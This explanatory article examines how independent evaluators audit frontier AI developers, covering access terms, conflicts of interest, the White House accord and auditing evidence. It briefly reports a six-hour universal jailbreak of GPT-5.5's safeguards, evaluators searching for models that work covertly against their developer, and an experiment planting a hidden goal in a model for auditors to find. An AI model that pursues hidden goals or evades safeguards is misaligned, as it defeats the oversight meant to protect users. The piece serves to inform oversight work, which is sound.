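Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's four conditions for a good evaluator: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Not all of Anthropic's evaluators meet them. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, is paid by Anthropic and already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators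 should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That rule seems sensible, since a consultancy that offends a client may lose other business worth far more than the audit fee.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Altman promised access like an employee's in September, and in November the company announced agreements with four assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects their terms:

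- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, to look for signs that models work covertly against their developer. They can't publish what staff tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently.
- METR examines misbehaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest so far.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are any good, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
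- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to. OpenAI can also ask for time to fix a fault before an assessor publishes, under one of the principles described in Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A short delay is reasonable if publication would help an attacker, but a long one would leave users unknowingly exposed.

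Assessors also depend on staff who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, remaining employees may be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

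#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It does not specify who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see or whom the auditor reports to. OpenAI presents its four agreements as a way of following the accord, which shows that the accord has had some effect. But the accord leaves much of the arrangement to each company, because Anthropic's more generous terms would satisfy the same provision.

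| As of December 2026 | Access | Independence | Timing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | The model, if necessary with fewer safeguards | Developer appoints a qualified outsider | Before a model enters the EU market, with exceptions | Voluntary code backed by binding duties and fines |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Non-profit that Anthropic can't veto | Since October, including unreleased models | Agreement with the company |
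| Four assessors at OpenAI | Different for each, within an agreed scope | Chosen by OpenAI, with limits on publication | Since November, in pilots of weeks or months | Agreements with the company |
| White House accord | Unspecified | Calls for an independent auditor | Unspecified | None |

The developers seem to accept that these arrangements are temporary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body for early 2027. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that OpenAI has also proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its own perplexity figures come from internal code that outsiders can't check, and the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

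### Does outside checking find what self-assessment misses?

Outside auditors can find faults that a company's own testing has not removed, but they cannot always check the fix. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on any request. OpenAI says it then fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly verify the final version, so users had only OpenAI's word that the fix had worked.

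METR's criticism of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report is a second example. However, the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach suggests that outsiders are limited in what they can do in a short time. The investigators had two days on site, later extended to six, and faced so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one investigator describing the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

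These are single cases, and reports tend to mention only the outsiders who found something. A better test is to plant a fault and see who finds it. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams that didn't know the goal to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. An experiment with one model and four teams is too small to settle the matter, but it supports the evaluators who want more access than a remote connection gives them.

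The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

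AI models are much harder to measure than chimney smoke, so the effect may differ in size, but evaluators would probably still be tempted to go easy on the companies that pay them. If OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to copy the Gujarat changes, assigning evaluators at random would be difficult while so few organisations can do the work. Paying evaluators from a central fund would be easier, and so would having a second evaluator repeat a sample of the first one's tests.
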